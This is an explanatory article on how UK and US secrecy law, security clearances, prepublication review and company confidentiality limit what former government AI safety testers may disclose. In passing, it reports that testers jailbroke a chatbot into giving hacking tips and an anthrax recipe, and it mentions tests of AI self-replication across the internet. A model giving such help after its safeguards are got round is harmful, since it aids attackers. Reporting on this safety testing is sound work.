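# How secrecy obligations from government AI safety work limit what researchers can say later

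## Government AI safety work and the secrecy duties that come with it

Governments employ researchers to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a chemical weapon or break into a company's network. These researchers work with material that few outsiders see, and in return they take on duties of secrecy, some of which last for life.

Many government AI safety researchers do not plan to stay. Some staff at the British institute that does this work call their time there a government "tour of duty", according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. They come from universities, AI companies and intelligence agencies, and presumably many will return to research or industry, or join the public debate about AI.

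What a researcher may say after leaving a government AI safety post depends on what the information is, where the duty of secrecy comes from and, in some cases, whether the researcher asked first. The general rules are public, but how they apply to a particular person also depends on the papers that person signed and is a question for a lawyer.

### Who does this work and what they see

In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does this work. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading models before and after their release. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

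The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its access to companies' development approaches as "privileged", but a Times reporter wrote that its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. AISI probably sees more of how companies defend their models than of how they build them. Its staff have credited Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, with giving them non-public tools and details of safeguards.

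The closest US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its work still use the name CAISI.

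NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure what the models can do when they don't refuse. The agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part.

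CAISI is responsible for leading the unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. It coordinates with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories. Much of the classified work now falls to the National Security Agency (NSA). A June 2026 executive order gave the NSA a central role in a voluntary scheme under which companies offer the government 30 days of early access to their most advanced models (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order also calls for a classified process to measure the models' hacking abilities. By August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to a top official (DiMolfetta, 2026).

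A tester's most sensitive finding may be quite short. The Star reported that an AISI team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem. Until the company fixes it, the finding is a working attack on a product the public is using. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

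Testers may also hold material from allied governments. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking abilities of a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Through such joint work, a researcher at either institute can learn information that belongs to the other country.

### Four sources of duty

Criminal law applies whether or not a researcher has signed anything. The main UK statute, the Official Secrets Act 1989, covers anyone who "is or has been" a government contractor or a Crown servant (ministers, civil servants, members of the armed forces and certain others who work for the state). It protects limited classes of information, including intelligence, defence and confidential material from other states. The Act sets no date after which a former official may disclose this information, and most of its offences carry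 up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The US has several secrecy statutes, of which the best known is the Espionage Act of 1917. The provisions that prosecutors most often use against leakers carry up to ten years in prison.

**Secrecy agreements** are contracts in which a person promises a government not to disclose protected information. The US government requires one, Standard Form 312, before it lets anyone see classified information, which is information it has formally marked or designated as needing protection (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026, *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*). The promise binds the signer indefinitely unless the government releases them in writing. A signer who breaks it can lose their job, their clearance and any money earned from the disclosure, even if they are never charged with a crime.

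**Employment rules** are set by the government as an employer. In the UK, *The Civil Service code* is part of a civil servant's contract. It forbids disclosing official information without authority, and this duty "continues to apply after you leave the Civil Service". Official information need not be classified. In its management code, the Civil Service (2016) describes the protected material as official information shared in confidence within government, or given to government in confidence by others. That could include the minutes of a routine meeting. A serving official who breaks the rule risks discipline or dismissal. The Crown can ask a court for an injunction against a former official, or for the profits of the breach.

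Rules about new jobs are separate from secrecy duties, and they do expire. The UK government's *Business appointment rules for Crown servants* apply for two years to senior civil servants and usually for one year to everyone else. When DSIT's Head of AI Incubation left in March 2026 for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, DSIT (2026) barred the official for one year from lobbying the government on the new employer's behalf, but allowed day-to-day contact with the department. It also told the official not to use privileged information from Crown service, and set no end date for that condition.

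**Company confidentiality** probably affects more of the daily work at AISI and CAISI than intelligence does. Companies that lend a government an unreleased model do so under agreed terms. In the US, these can take the form of a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale AI used a CRADA for the chemistry test it built with CAISI. Companies also have to be careful about what they say. When asked about other work with the centre, Scale's head of policy said the company could not share details.

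The federal statute on cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs (15 U.S.C. 3710a), forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company supplies, with no time limit. The agency may protect comparable information from the joint work for up to five years. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses company secrets without authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. NIST's announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI does not give their confidentiality terms or the duration of those terms.

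The UK employment rule covers company material as information that others gave to government in confidence. A company could also try to sue the researcher directly. English courts enforce duties of confidence against individuals who knew the information was confidential, generally for as long as it stays that way.

Duties of secrecy to the government and to a company are cumulative. A department can give a former official permission to publish as far as its own interests go, but that does not necessarily waive the company's rights. Similarly, a company may be happy to discuss a flaw it has fixed while the government still wants to protect the test that found it. The Civil Service Commission (2025) warns people applying to take up outside jobs that they may owe further confidentiality "under the Official Secrets Act, the Civil Service Code or otherwise".

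### What a clearance does

A security clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may have access to sensitive or classified information. The holder's duty of secrecy comes from a separate source, though people often talk as if the clearance imposed it.

The US procedure separates vetting from the promise of secrecy. Walsh and colleagues list the requirements for seeing classified information: a favourable vetting decision, an agency that sponsors the person for a post requiring access, a need for the information, any required briefing, and a signed Form 312, which contains the promise of secrecy. The UK also separates them. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2017) describes vetting as a way to judge whether someone would be a security risk in a sensitive post. The duty not to disclose rests on statute and on the employment rules.

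A person can owe secrecy without ever having held a clearance. Every UK civil servant goes through a basic recruitment check of identity, recent employment, right to work and unspent criminal convictions. The Cabinet Office does not count this check as a formal clearance, but passing it allows occasional access to material marked SECRET. The Official Secrets Act can apply to what someone with only this check sees, just as it can for a fully vetted colleague.

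Secrecy duties continue after a clearance ends. When a US employee moves to a job that needs no classified access, the clearance may become inactive. They then stop receiving new classified information, but they still know what they learned before. They remain bound by the secrecy agreement they signed and by a criminal law that applies to people who used to work for the government.

### Bans, duties to ask first, and self-censorship

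A ban on disclosure covers a particular category of information. The researcher may not reveal that information without what UK law calls lawful authority, the official duty or permission that makes a disclosure legal. The ban does not restrict what the researcher says about anything else, though other rules may.

Some secrecy duties require researchers to ask permission before publishing. In the US, this usually takes the form of prepublication review, which requires them to submit writing or speeches to a government agency for approval before making them public. An author can break such a rule by publishing an article without submitting it, even if it contains no secrets.

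The UK management code requires civil servants to clear in advance any material for publication that draws on official information *or experience*. This wording is broad, since most of the professional skill of a researcher whose job was to break AI models is official experience. But the rule refers to civil servants, and unlike the duty of confidentiality, it has no clause extending it to people who have left. A separate rule on memoirs expressly covers former officials, who need permission from the head of their department and the head of the Home Civil Service before they commit to publishing one.

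Self-censorship means staying quiet when no rule requires it. Researchers may do this because the boundary is unclear and silence feels safer, or because they want to work in government again. One of the thirteen guidelines that US officials use to decide on clearances concerns the handling of protected information, so even an accusation that leads nowhere could hurt their chances. Researchers may also stay quiet because the information is dangerous. The Times reporter watched AISI staff trick a chatbot into giving a recipe for anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons. A researcher with no legal duty might make the same choice. Outsiders usually cannot tell why a particular researcher is silent.

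An agency's decision not to publish also affects what its former staff can discuss. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. But NIST has since posted draft guidance and assessments of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Researchers who worked on these can cite a public document, unlike those who tested American models whose results were never published.

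### Five test acts

These distinctions are easier to see in particular cases. Here are five things that a former government AI researcher might want to do:

1. Publish new research in the same field, done after leaving.
2. Criticise government AI policy in general terms.
3. Describe an unpublished model weakness found in a government test.
4. Confirm or discuss a classified result that has leaked.
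5. Take a safety concern to a legislator.

A researcher's later work may repeat nothing from the government job, although what they saw there may have influenced their choice of topic. General criticism of policy may also contain no official facts. Whether a country's secrecy rules restrict such work can therefore depend on whether they cover only information or also opinions that draw on experience.

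The sources of duty are most likely to overlap in the case of the unpublished weakness. A single finding can be both a company's secret and a department's confidential record, and it may also be classified, depending on where the test took place and what it drew on. Anyone can already read the leaked result, but a former official who discusses it confirms that it is real. Whether the last act is lawful depends on who receives the information. A legislator is part of the state, but that does not settle whether a former official may pass protected details to a Member of Parliament or a member of Congress.

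## The UK Official Secrets Act and the AI Security Institute

The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to people because of the job they hold. Every civil servant is a Crown servant, so a researcher who joins AISI's staff is covered from the first day. Consultants and people on loan from a company or university probably count as contractors, a category that includes anyone who provides services to a minister or the civil service.

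"Signing the Official Secrets Act" only confirms that the signer knows about the law. In 1978, a minister explained that the earlier Acts bound anyone entrusted with official information "whether or not he or she signs a declaration" (Hansard, *HC Deb 02 March 1978 vol 945 c321W*).

*Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced in July that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office from DSIT, the science department, which the government is breaking up. AISI's civil servants are Crown servants in either department, but a former employee who wants permission to publish would presumably now ask the Cabinet Office.

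### What the Act protects

The Act protects information according to its subject and never mentions classification markings. For people who have worked for the state, the protected subjects are security and intelligence, defence, international relations, and crime. An unmarked notebook on one of these subjects could be covered, and a paper marked SECRET could in principle fall outside all of them.

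The strictest rule, section 1(1), applies to members of the intelligence services and to "notified persons", whom a minister has told in writing that they are subject to it. They commit an offence if they disclose, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence that they got through that work. The prosecution does not have to show that the disclosure did any harm. A false statement also counts if the speaker presents it as such a disclosure.

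Other Crown servants and contractors commit an offence under section 1(3) only if they make a damaging disclosure, meaning one that harms or would be likely to harm the work of the intelligence services. A disclosure also counts as damaging if the information belongs to a class whose disclosure would be likely to cause such harm. Suppose GCHQ tells an AISI team which hacking group is using a particular AI model. A GCHQ officer who repeats this in public commits an offence even if the group has already disbanded. To convict an ordinary AISI researcher who repeats it, the prosecution would have to show actual or likely damage, for instance because the remark revealed how GCHQ watches such groups.

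Defence information includes military plans, equipment and research on that equipment. An AISI researcher might help test whether a model can plan drone missions, using real data on which units are ready to deploy. Publishing the data would be an offence if it damaged the armed forces' ability to do their job, endangered British interests abroad, or was likely to do either.

The rule on international relations also covers confidential information from another state. If CAISI shared unpublished test results with AISI in confidence, those results would qualify. A disclosure must again be damaging, but section 3(3) makes this much easier to prove because the material's confidentiality "may be sufficient" to show that harm was likely. A former tester who thinks the American results are harmless could easily be wrong about whether disclosing them is damaging under the Act.

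Section 4 covers information whose disclosure leads to a crime, makes it harder to prevent or detect one, or would be likely to do either. The obvious AI example is a working jailbreak, which gets past a public chatbot's safeguards and makes it help with hacking. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, but the wording fits an unfixed flaw quite well. Section 4 also protects information from phone taps and other interception under warrant, regardless of the effect of disclosing it.

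A separate offence covers disclosing official information that could give someone access to protected material, such as the password for a server that holds test results. Civil servants can also commit an offence by keeping protected documents against their official duty, so a researcher who keeps such documents after leaving can break the law without disclosing them.

### Permission, knowledge and information already public

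A serving civil servant has lawful authority to disclose information when doing so is part of their official duty. This lets AISI staff brief a company about a flaw in its model or publish a paper that the institute has approved.

Former civil servants have no official duties, so the tests for lawful disclosure differ from those for serving staff. Under section 7(3), they may disclose protected information to a Crown servant for the purposes of that servant's job or, with official authorisation, to anyone. Crown servants include ministers and police officers, but not journalists, new employers or ordinary Members of Parliament.

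A private lawyer is not a Crown servant, so people who want advice about what they may say can describe their situation in general terms but may need authorisation before they share protected details. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in *Protection of official data* (2020) that some of these disclosures be allowed if the lawyer has a security clearance and secure premises. Parliament has not changed the Act to allow this.

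Defendants can argue that they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the information fell under the Act or that disclosing it would be damaging. A similar defence covers people who reasonably believed they had lawful authority. The Act's wording requires defendants to prove their ignorance. But in *R v Keogh* (2007), a case about a leaked record of a meeting between Tony Blair and George W. Bush, the Court of Appeal held that for the offences covering defence and international relations, defendants need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it. The ruling would probably not help an AISI tester much, because someone who wrote the report on a dangerous flaw would struggle to claim they did not know it was dangerous.

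The Act has no general exception for information that is already public. Section 6 has one, but only for material that Britain gave another state in confidence and that state then chose to publish. Otherwise, earlier publication matters mainly as evidence about damage, because repeating public information may do no further harm. That argument does not help someone charged under section 1(1), where damage is irrelevant.

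Prosecutors in England and Wales need the Attorney General's consent to bring most charges under the Act. For information likely to help crime, such as the jailbreak, they need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions instead. The maximum sentence is still two years, as the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Response from the Cabinet Office, following oral evidence session* (2026) confirms, and the fine is unlimited.

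The Act also has a gap that matters for an institute with many foreign staff. It covers disclosures made abroad only if the person is a British citizen or a Crown servant. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. An American who leaves AISI and discloses something after returning home is probably outside the 1989 Act, though not necessarily outside other laws. The Law Commission wanted to close this gap for contractors and notified persons.

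### Confidentiality claims and work for foreign states

The government can also sue under the civil law of confidence, which covers far more than the Act's protected subjects. In the *Spycatcher* case (1988), about the memoirs of a former MI5 officer, the House of Lords held that the government must show that publication would harm the public interest. It refused to stop newspapers from printing material already available worldwide. Civil courts also recognise a public interest defence.

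The civil service rule that former staff must ask before publishing a memoir probably has little effect on research, since a technical paper is presumably not a memoir, though a long personal essay about life inside AISI might count as one.

A former researcher who goes to work with a foreign state could face much heavier penalties under the National Security Act 2023, which replaced the older espionage laws. The Act, as reproduced in vLex's *National Security Act 2023* (2023), defines protected information to include anything to which access is restricted to protect the UK's safety or interests. The maximum sentence for obtaining or disclosing it is life imprisonment, and the offence applies anywhere in the world. But the prosecution must also show a link to a foreign power and a purpose that the person knew, or ought to have known, was prejudicial to the UK.

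Friendly governments also count as foreign powers, so a job at CAISI could establish the foreign link, but an ordinary job there would not establish the prejudicial purpose. Passing AISI's private test methods to a hostile state's laboratory might well establish both. The Act also has a separate trade secrets offence, which could matter to someone who has seen the inner workings of a company's model.

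Since July 2026 the Home Secretary has also been able to designate organisations that carry out hostile activity for foreign states. Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* explains that supporting or assisting a designated organisation, or obtaining a material benefit from one, can be a crime. A salary or research grant looks like a material benefit, so a researcher would need to check the list before accepting one from a state-linked organisation.

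### What AISI's public documents show

The AI Security Institute (AISI) requires the usual baseline check of everyone it hires. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advert for technical staff, states a "strong preference" for people who could get counter-terrorist check clearance and asks for higher clearance only by exception. This suggests that most technical staff do not routinely handle top-secret intelligence.

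The same advert offers "opportunities to publish and collaborate externally". But the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* says the institute cannot publish "the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive. It also leaves out the details of the institute's work on dual-use science, which is research that could help people make weapons as well as medicines.

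The agenda includes quite a lot of detail about other work. It states that AISI had built more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability, and it describes a set of 50 tasks for measuring whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. Former staff can safely repeat these facts, though not necessarily the contents of unpublished tests. Someone who worked on biological risks probably has much less public material to cite after leaving than a colleague who studied self-replication.

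There is no public evidence on whether any AISI staff are notified persons, but this proves little because the government does not announce who they are. Hansard's *HC Deb 10 March 1989 vol 148 cc12-3W* (1989) records the Home Secretary, Douglas Hurd, declining to list them while the Act was still a bill. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019) cite members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and some lawyers as examples of notified persons. Researchers should know their own status, because a minister has to serve the notice on them in writing.

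A minister may notify someone whose work is connected with the intelligence services if national security requires it. Some AISI staff could plausibly qualify, because AISI works on hacking risks with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Each notice lasts five years unless the minister renews or revokes it. After a notice ends, the secrecy duty still covers anything the person learned while the notice was in force.

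Notification would matter most for harmless details. Information "relating to security or intelligence" includes information that the intelligence services hold, so on a literal reading it could include a routine AISI report that GCHQ has a copy of. A notified person who quoted a line from that report could commit an offence under section 1 even if this was not damaging, whereas a former researcher who had not been notified would commit one only if it was. Notification would not change the rules for AISI work that has nothing to do with intelligence.

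Staff who come from an intelligence agency need no notice, because section 1(1) already covers what they learned there. One example is Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ as interim director (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). AISI now has two other directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

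### Whether the public interest should be a defence

The Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public interest defence, so a former tester prosecuted under it for revealing that ministers ignored a warning about a dangerous model could not defend the disclosure by showing that the public clearly benefited from it.

The leading case is *R v Shayler* (2002). David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, had given secret documents to a newspaper and argued that they exposed wrongdoing. The House of Lords held that the Act allows no public interest defence to the charges he faced, and that this is compatible with the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges stressed that the ban was not absolute, because former officers could take their concerns to certain officials or ask for permission to publish, and could ask a court to review a refusal. A jury later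 convicted Shayler, who received a six-month sentence.

This reasoning depends on the official routes working. The Law Commission doubted that they always do, and concluded that prosecuting some disclosures under the Act might breach Article 10. It proposed an independent commissioner who could investigate serious wrongdoing quickly and compel people to cooperate. For cases where that was not enough, it recommended a public interest defence. Defendants would have to prove that it was in the public interest for the recipient to know the information, and that the way they disclosed it was also in the public interest, so someone who published one warning would have a better chance than someone who published AISI's whole archive.

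The Law Commission's 2017 proposals would have ruled out any such defence, according to Open Rights Group's *Law Commission Consultation on Protection of Official Data 2017* (2017). Its 2020 package reversed that position but also included changes that were less favourable to whistleblowers. In most cases against officials, a test of the person's state of mind would have replaced the need to prove damage. The Commission also asked Parliament to consider longer sentences.

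The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg reported that the government "firmly rejected" the defence. One argument against it is that officials who leak seldom know all the relevant facts. A tester may know about a flaw without knowing that the company will fix it next week, or that an intelligence agency is watching the people who exploit it. Even if a jury acquits the leaker, the information stays public. A trial about the public interest could also force prosecutors to reveal more secrets in court.

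Ministers also argue that leaks are unnecessary. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that existing channels let intelligence staff raise concerns without public disclosure (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security*, 2026). But most AISI researchers are not intelligence staff, so his answer offers them little reassurance.

The worry about partial knowledge seems strong for working jailbreaks, which can do harm within hours of publication. It is much weaker for a claim that officials withheld a warning, because the details needed to support the claim may be harmless. The Law Commission's test could distinguish between these cases. Under current law, the distinction depends largely on the damage requirement and on decisions about whether to prosecute.

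Jarvis also said the government was not considering reform. Andy Burnham has since become prime minister, but as of early December 2026 the government does not seem to have announced a plan to amend the disclosure offences. A bill to make officials act with "transparency and frankness" went to the House of Lords in July, according to Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026), but it does not rewrite the 1989 Act. In October the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened a consultation, *Whistleblowing* (2026). Under current employment law, whistleblowers lose their protection if making the disclosure is a crime, so the law does not protect those who breach the 1989 Act.

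### The five acts under UK law

A former AISI researcher can generally publish new research in the same field lawfully, usually without asking first, because the Act restricts information they got through the job rather than the subject itself. For example, a new jailbreak they find by testing a public model after leaving did not come from AISI. It is uncertain whether the Act restricts a paper that depends on an unpublished AISI method, or on knowing from secret tests which approach would work. Dated notes could help show that the researcher reached the result independently. More cases are uncertain for a notified person, because disclosing even a harmless detail about intelligence work could be an offence.

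General criticism of government AI policy is lawful too. A former researcher can call the government's testing rules weak or say AISI should have more power. The legal risk comes from supporting these opinions with inside facts. Saying "Ministers saw our results and did nothing" discloses official business, and might breach the duty of confidentiality even if it is not a crime. Remarks like "if you had seen the intelligence I saw" are especially risky for a notified person, because even a vague hint could count as a disclosure.

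Describing an unpublished flaw is the riskiest of the five for an ordinary former tester. If the flaw can still be exploited and could help criminals, disclosing it without permission is probably an offence under section 4. If the company has fixed it, the criminal case is weaker, but the finding may still reveal a secret test method or belong to the company or an allied government. The safest way to get a forgotten flaw fixed is to report it to AISI, whose serving staff can pass it on. Reporting it directly to the company is less clearly lawful, because the company's employees are not Crown servants.

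Confirming a leaked classified result is an offence for a notified person if it concerns security or intelligence and they learned it through the notified work. Whether it is an offence for other former staff is uncertain. The leak may already have done most of the harm, but an insider's confirmation can do more by showing a foreign state that a doubtful document is real. Sharing a news story without comment is safer than confirming what it says. If the researcher never saw the result at work, section 5 applies instead. Under that section, disclosing leaked intelligence, defence or diplomatic material is an offence only if the disclosure is damaging and the person knew, or had reason to believe, that it would be.

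A former researcher can lawfully tell an MP that AI testing is too slow or that the law needs changing. But an ordinary MP is not a Crown servant, so giving them protected details without authorisation can be an offence, subject to the same damage rules as telling anyone else. Ministers are Crown servants, so the researcher may give a minister protected details for the purposes of the minister's job. Parliamentary privilege, which protects speech in Parliament's proceedings, probably gives some protection to formal evidence to a committee. It is much less clear whether it would cover a private letter to an MP.

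## US security clearances, secrecy agreements and prepublication review

In the US, a former government researcher's freedom to publish depends heavily on which agreements they signed. The Espionage Act and other statutes make some leaks a crime, as the Official Secrets Act does in the UK. But the duty to seek approval before publishing comes mostly from contracts and agency rules, and it varies a lot between posts.

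### What Form 312 commits a researcher to

People sign Standard Form 312 before they see classified information. Paragraph 1 of the form treats unmarked documents and spoken remarks as classified if their content is classified. It also covers some material that an agency is still deciding whether to classify. A tester who hears a result in a secure briefing therefore can't assume it is unclassified just because they never saw it marked.

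In Form 312's central promise, in paragraph 3, the signer agrees to "never divulge" classified information unless they have officially verified that the recipient may receive it, or have written permission. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must check with an authorised official before disclosing it, but the form contains no general duty to submit articles for review.

The signer gives up any earnings from a disclosure and accepts that the government may ask a court to block publication. They must return classified material when they leave, but under paragraph 8 the promises have no end date.

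The 2013 revision of the classified information nondisclosure agreement added paragraph 10, according to the Federation of American Scientists post *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. The paragraph preserves employees' existing rights to communicate with Congress, to report wrongdoing to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) and to use other whistleblower protections.

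### Intelligence material and wider agency rules

People who need access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) sign a second agreement, Form 4414. SCI is classified information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis that agencies keep within special access systems. The separate agreement dates back to at least 1988, when the congressional auditor GAO described earlier versions of it.

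Form 4414 adds prepublication review. Judge Niemeyer (2021) quoted its main terms in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*. Signers must send their drafts, even of novels, to the agency that gave them access if the text includes SCI or claims to, describes activities connected with SCI, or draws on material they have reason to think came from it. This duty continues after they leave.

So two researchers who both say they had a Top Secret clearance may have quite different duties. One who signed only Form 312 has promised to keep secrets, while one who also signed Form 4414 has promised to submit some of their writing too. Agencies can widen the duty further through their own rules. These are the ones Niemeyer described in 2021:

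| Agency | What former staff must submit | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Material that mentions the CIA, or intelligence data or activities, on subjects where the author had classified access | Review usually within 30 days |
| Defense Department | Official department information about military matters, national security or subjects of significant concern to it | Authors should send papers 10 working days before publication and books 30 working days before |
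| NSA | Material that may not comply with its ban on publishing protected information | Target of 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Any publication that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 calendar days, if resources allow |

ODNI's rule is broad enough to cover a short opinion piece about AI and national security. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which is not on this list. A CAISI evaluator who signed only Form 312 therefore seems to have no general duty to submit papers after leaving, unless another agreement adds one.

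### Restricted Data

Most information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it, but nuclear weapons information is classified by statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in this category until the government removes it. Lawyers often call such information "born secret" because the definition covers it from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has seen it.

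On a literal reading, this includes ideas that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author said he had used only public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional when applied to private work.

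The rules on Restricted Data are awkward for anyone testing AI on nuclear questions. If an evaluator asks a chatbot how to solve a problem in bomb design and it combines published physics into a correct answer, that answer may be Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen. The evaluator's grade is also sensitive, because marking the answer correct reveals something the government knows. Even a list of the questions a model failed could help someone work out which of its other answers to trust.

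The problem continues after the evaluator leaves. A former tester who finds a new jailbreak for hacking can usually show that the work is independent, but that argument doesn't help a former nuclear tester who gets weapons details from a public model, because information can be Restricted Data even if it didn't come from the government. Disclosing it can carry up to ten years in prison if the person has reason to believe it will injure the US or help a foreign nation. The sentence can be longer if they intend that result.

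### How a review works

A former intelligence official who wants to publish a paper on AI and hacking must send the draft to the review office before showing it to anyone without the right access. The Justice Department's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), expressly includes publishers and co-authors among the people who must wait. This process suits a memoir better than a research paper, which several people usually write together from the start.

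Reviewers look for classified or otherwise protected information. They can send the draft to any other agency with an interest in it, which often delays the review. The author then gets permission to publish, or a list of passages to cut. An author who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then go to court, although judges usually defer to agencies on what could harm national security.

An author who skips the review can lose the profits from a work even if it contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court gave the government all his profits from the book, even though the government had accepted for the purposes of the case that it contained no classified information. The Court called the agreement a "reasonable means" of protecting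 both secrets and the appearance of confidentiality that intelligence work depends on. Three justices dissented, partly because they thought the remedy was disproportionate to a breach that had revealed nothing secret.

### *Edgar v. Haines*

In April 2019 five former officials challenged the prepublication review systems of the CIA, the Defense Department, the NSA and ODNI. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute represented them.

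Timothy Edgar, who had worked at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), submitted a book on surveillance for prepublication review in October 2016 and got it back in January 2017. The reviewers required cuts, some of which concerned events after he had left government. He accepted the cuts to avoid delay and stay on good terms with the reviewers. Richard Immerman, also formerly of ODNI, waited from January to July 2013 for a review of his history of the CIA. He appealed the agencies' removals and eventually published about 80% of the text they had first removed.

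Melvin Goodman, a former CIA officer, waited eleven months for the review of one book, although earlier reviews of his work had typically taken less than two. Mark Fallon, who had worked for the Defense Department, submitted a book on torture policy in January 2017 and waited until August. According to the ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines* page, the book had 113 redactions, many of them covering public information. Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine officer, published a memoir without review and feared a penalty.

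These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, and the courts dismissed the case before testing them at a trial. They mostly concern whole books, so a ten-page paper may take less time to review. But Immerman's appeal is fairly strong evidence that reviewers cut too much, because the agencies agreed to restore most of what they had removed.

The plaintiffs argued that the system violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it gave officials too much discretion and set no binding deadlines. They objected that the rules covered too many people and subjects, and let officials cut information that was already public or that the author had learned elsewhere. They also argued that the rules were too vague under the Fifth Amendment, because phrases like "pertains to" and "subjects of significant concern" left authors guessing about what to submit.

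In June 2021 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government. It found that the plaintiffs could sue because the rules could reasonably deter people from speaking. But it held that they had given up much of their First Amendment claim by signing the agreements, and that the remaining restrictions were reasonable. Judge Niemeyer compared review to a funnel, since many drafts go in but reviewers remove only the protected parts. The court thought the submission rules were broad but clear enough, and that a few slow reviews did not make the whole system unconstitutional.

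The court also reasoned that a former official who repeats information already in public may confirm it, whereas a reporter can only guess that it is true. It applied this reasoning even to events after the official had left, because readers may assume that a former insider knows about them.

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Edgar v. Haines* on 23 May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's page on the case. The Fourth Circuit had rejected only a challenge to the rules as a whole, so an author can still sue over how an agency handles a particular manuscript.

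The government's main argument for review is that authors can't judge the danger alone. A harmless-looking detail may expose a source when a reader combines it with something the author never knew, and it can't be taken back after publication. Critics accept that agencies need to protect real secrets. Their objections support reforms such as binding deadlines, limiting the duty to submit to people who had access to SCI, and protecting information that is already public. Deadlines seem the easiest to defend because agencies could still remove every real secret, though they would probably need more reviewers. An exception for public information is harder to defend because an author with inside knowledge may confirm that information by repeating it.

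The Fourth Circuit recognised that slow review can delay speech "to a time when its only relevance was to historians". A warning about a particular AI model could reach that point within a year, so the delay matters more in AI than in most history writing.

### What this means for AI posts

Much of CAISI's work is unclassified, but it can still be confidential. FedScoop describes a chemistry test that Scale AI built with the centre. Scale reported that the best models answered about 67% of the 600 questions correctly, but it withholds the test data so that developers can't train models on it. A former evaluator can discuss the published score but not the hidden questions.

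A proposed nondisclosure agreement could extend written secrecy promises to much more unclassified work. The government's human resources agency proposed it in May 2026 to cover "all non-public, confidential, or proprietary information", including internal discussions before a decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House plans to issue NDAs for federal workers to prevent leaks* (2026). Each agency would choose whether to use it, but an employee who refused to sign could lose their job. The agreement would stay in force after people changed employers, according to SHRM's *White House Proposes Governmentwide NDA for Federal Workers*.

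The Office of Personnel Management's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) presents the form as a record of duties that employees already have. In June, when the form was still a draft, Protect Democracy (2026) and other groups strongly opposed it and disputed that description. Under the draft, agencies using the form would mention it in job adverts, so applicants can check there.

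The company agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 allow classified testing. An evaluator who sees classified information in that testing will have signed Form 312, and one who also needs access to SCI will have signed Form 4414. NSA jobs generally require a Top Secret clearance with SCI access, so the agency's testers would normally sign both. The Energy Department's laboratories do much unclassified AI research, but staff who work with Restricted Data need one of the department's own clearances.

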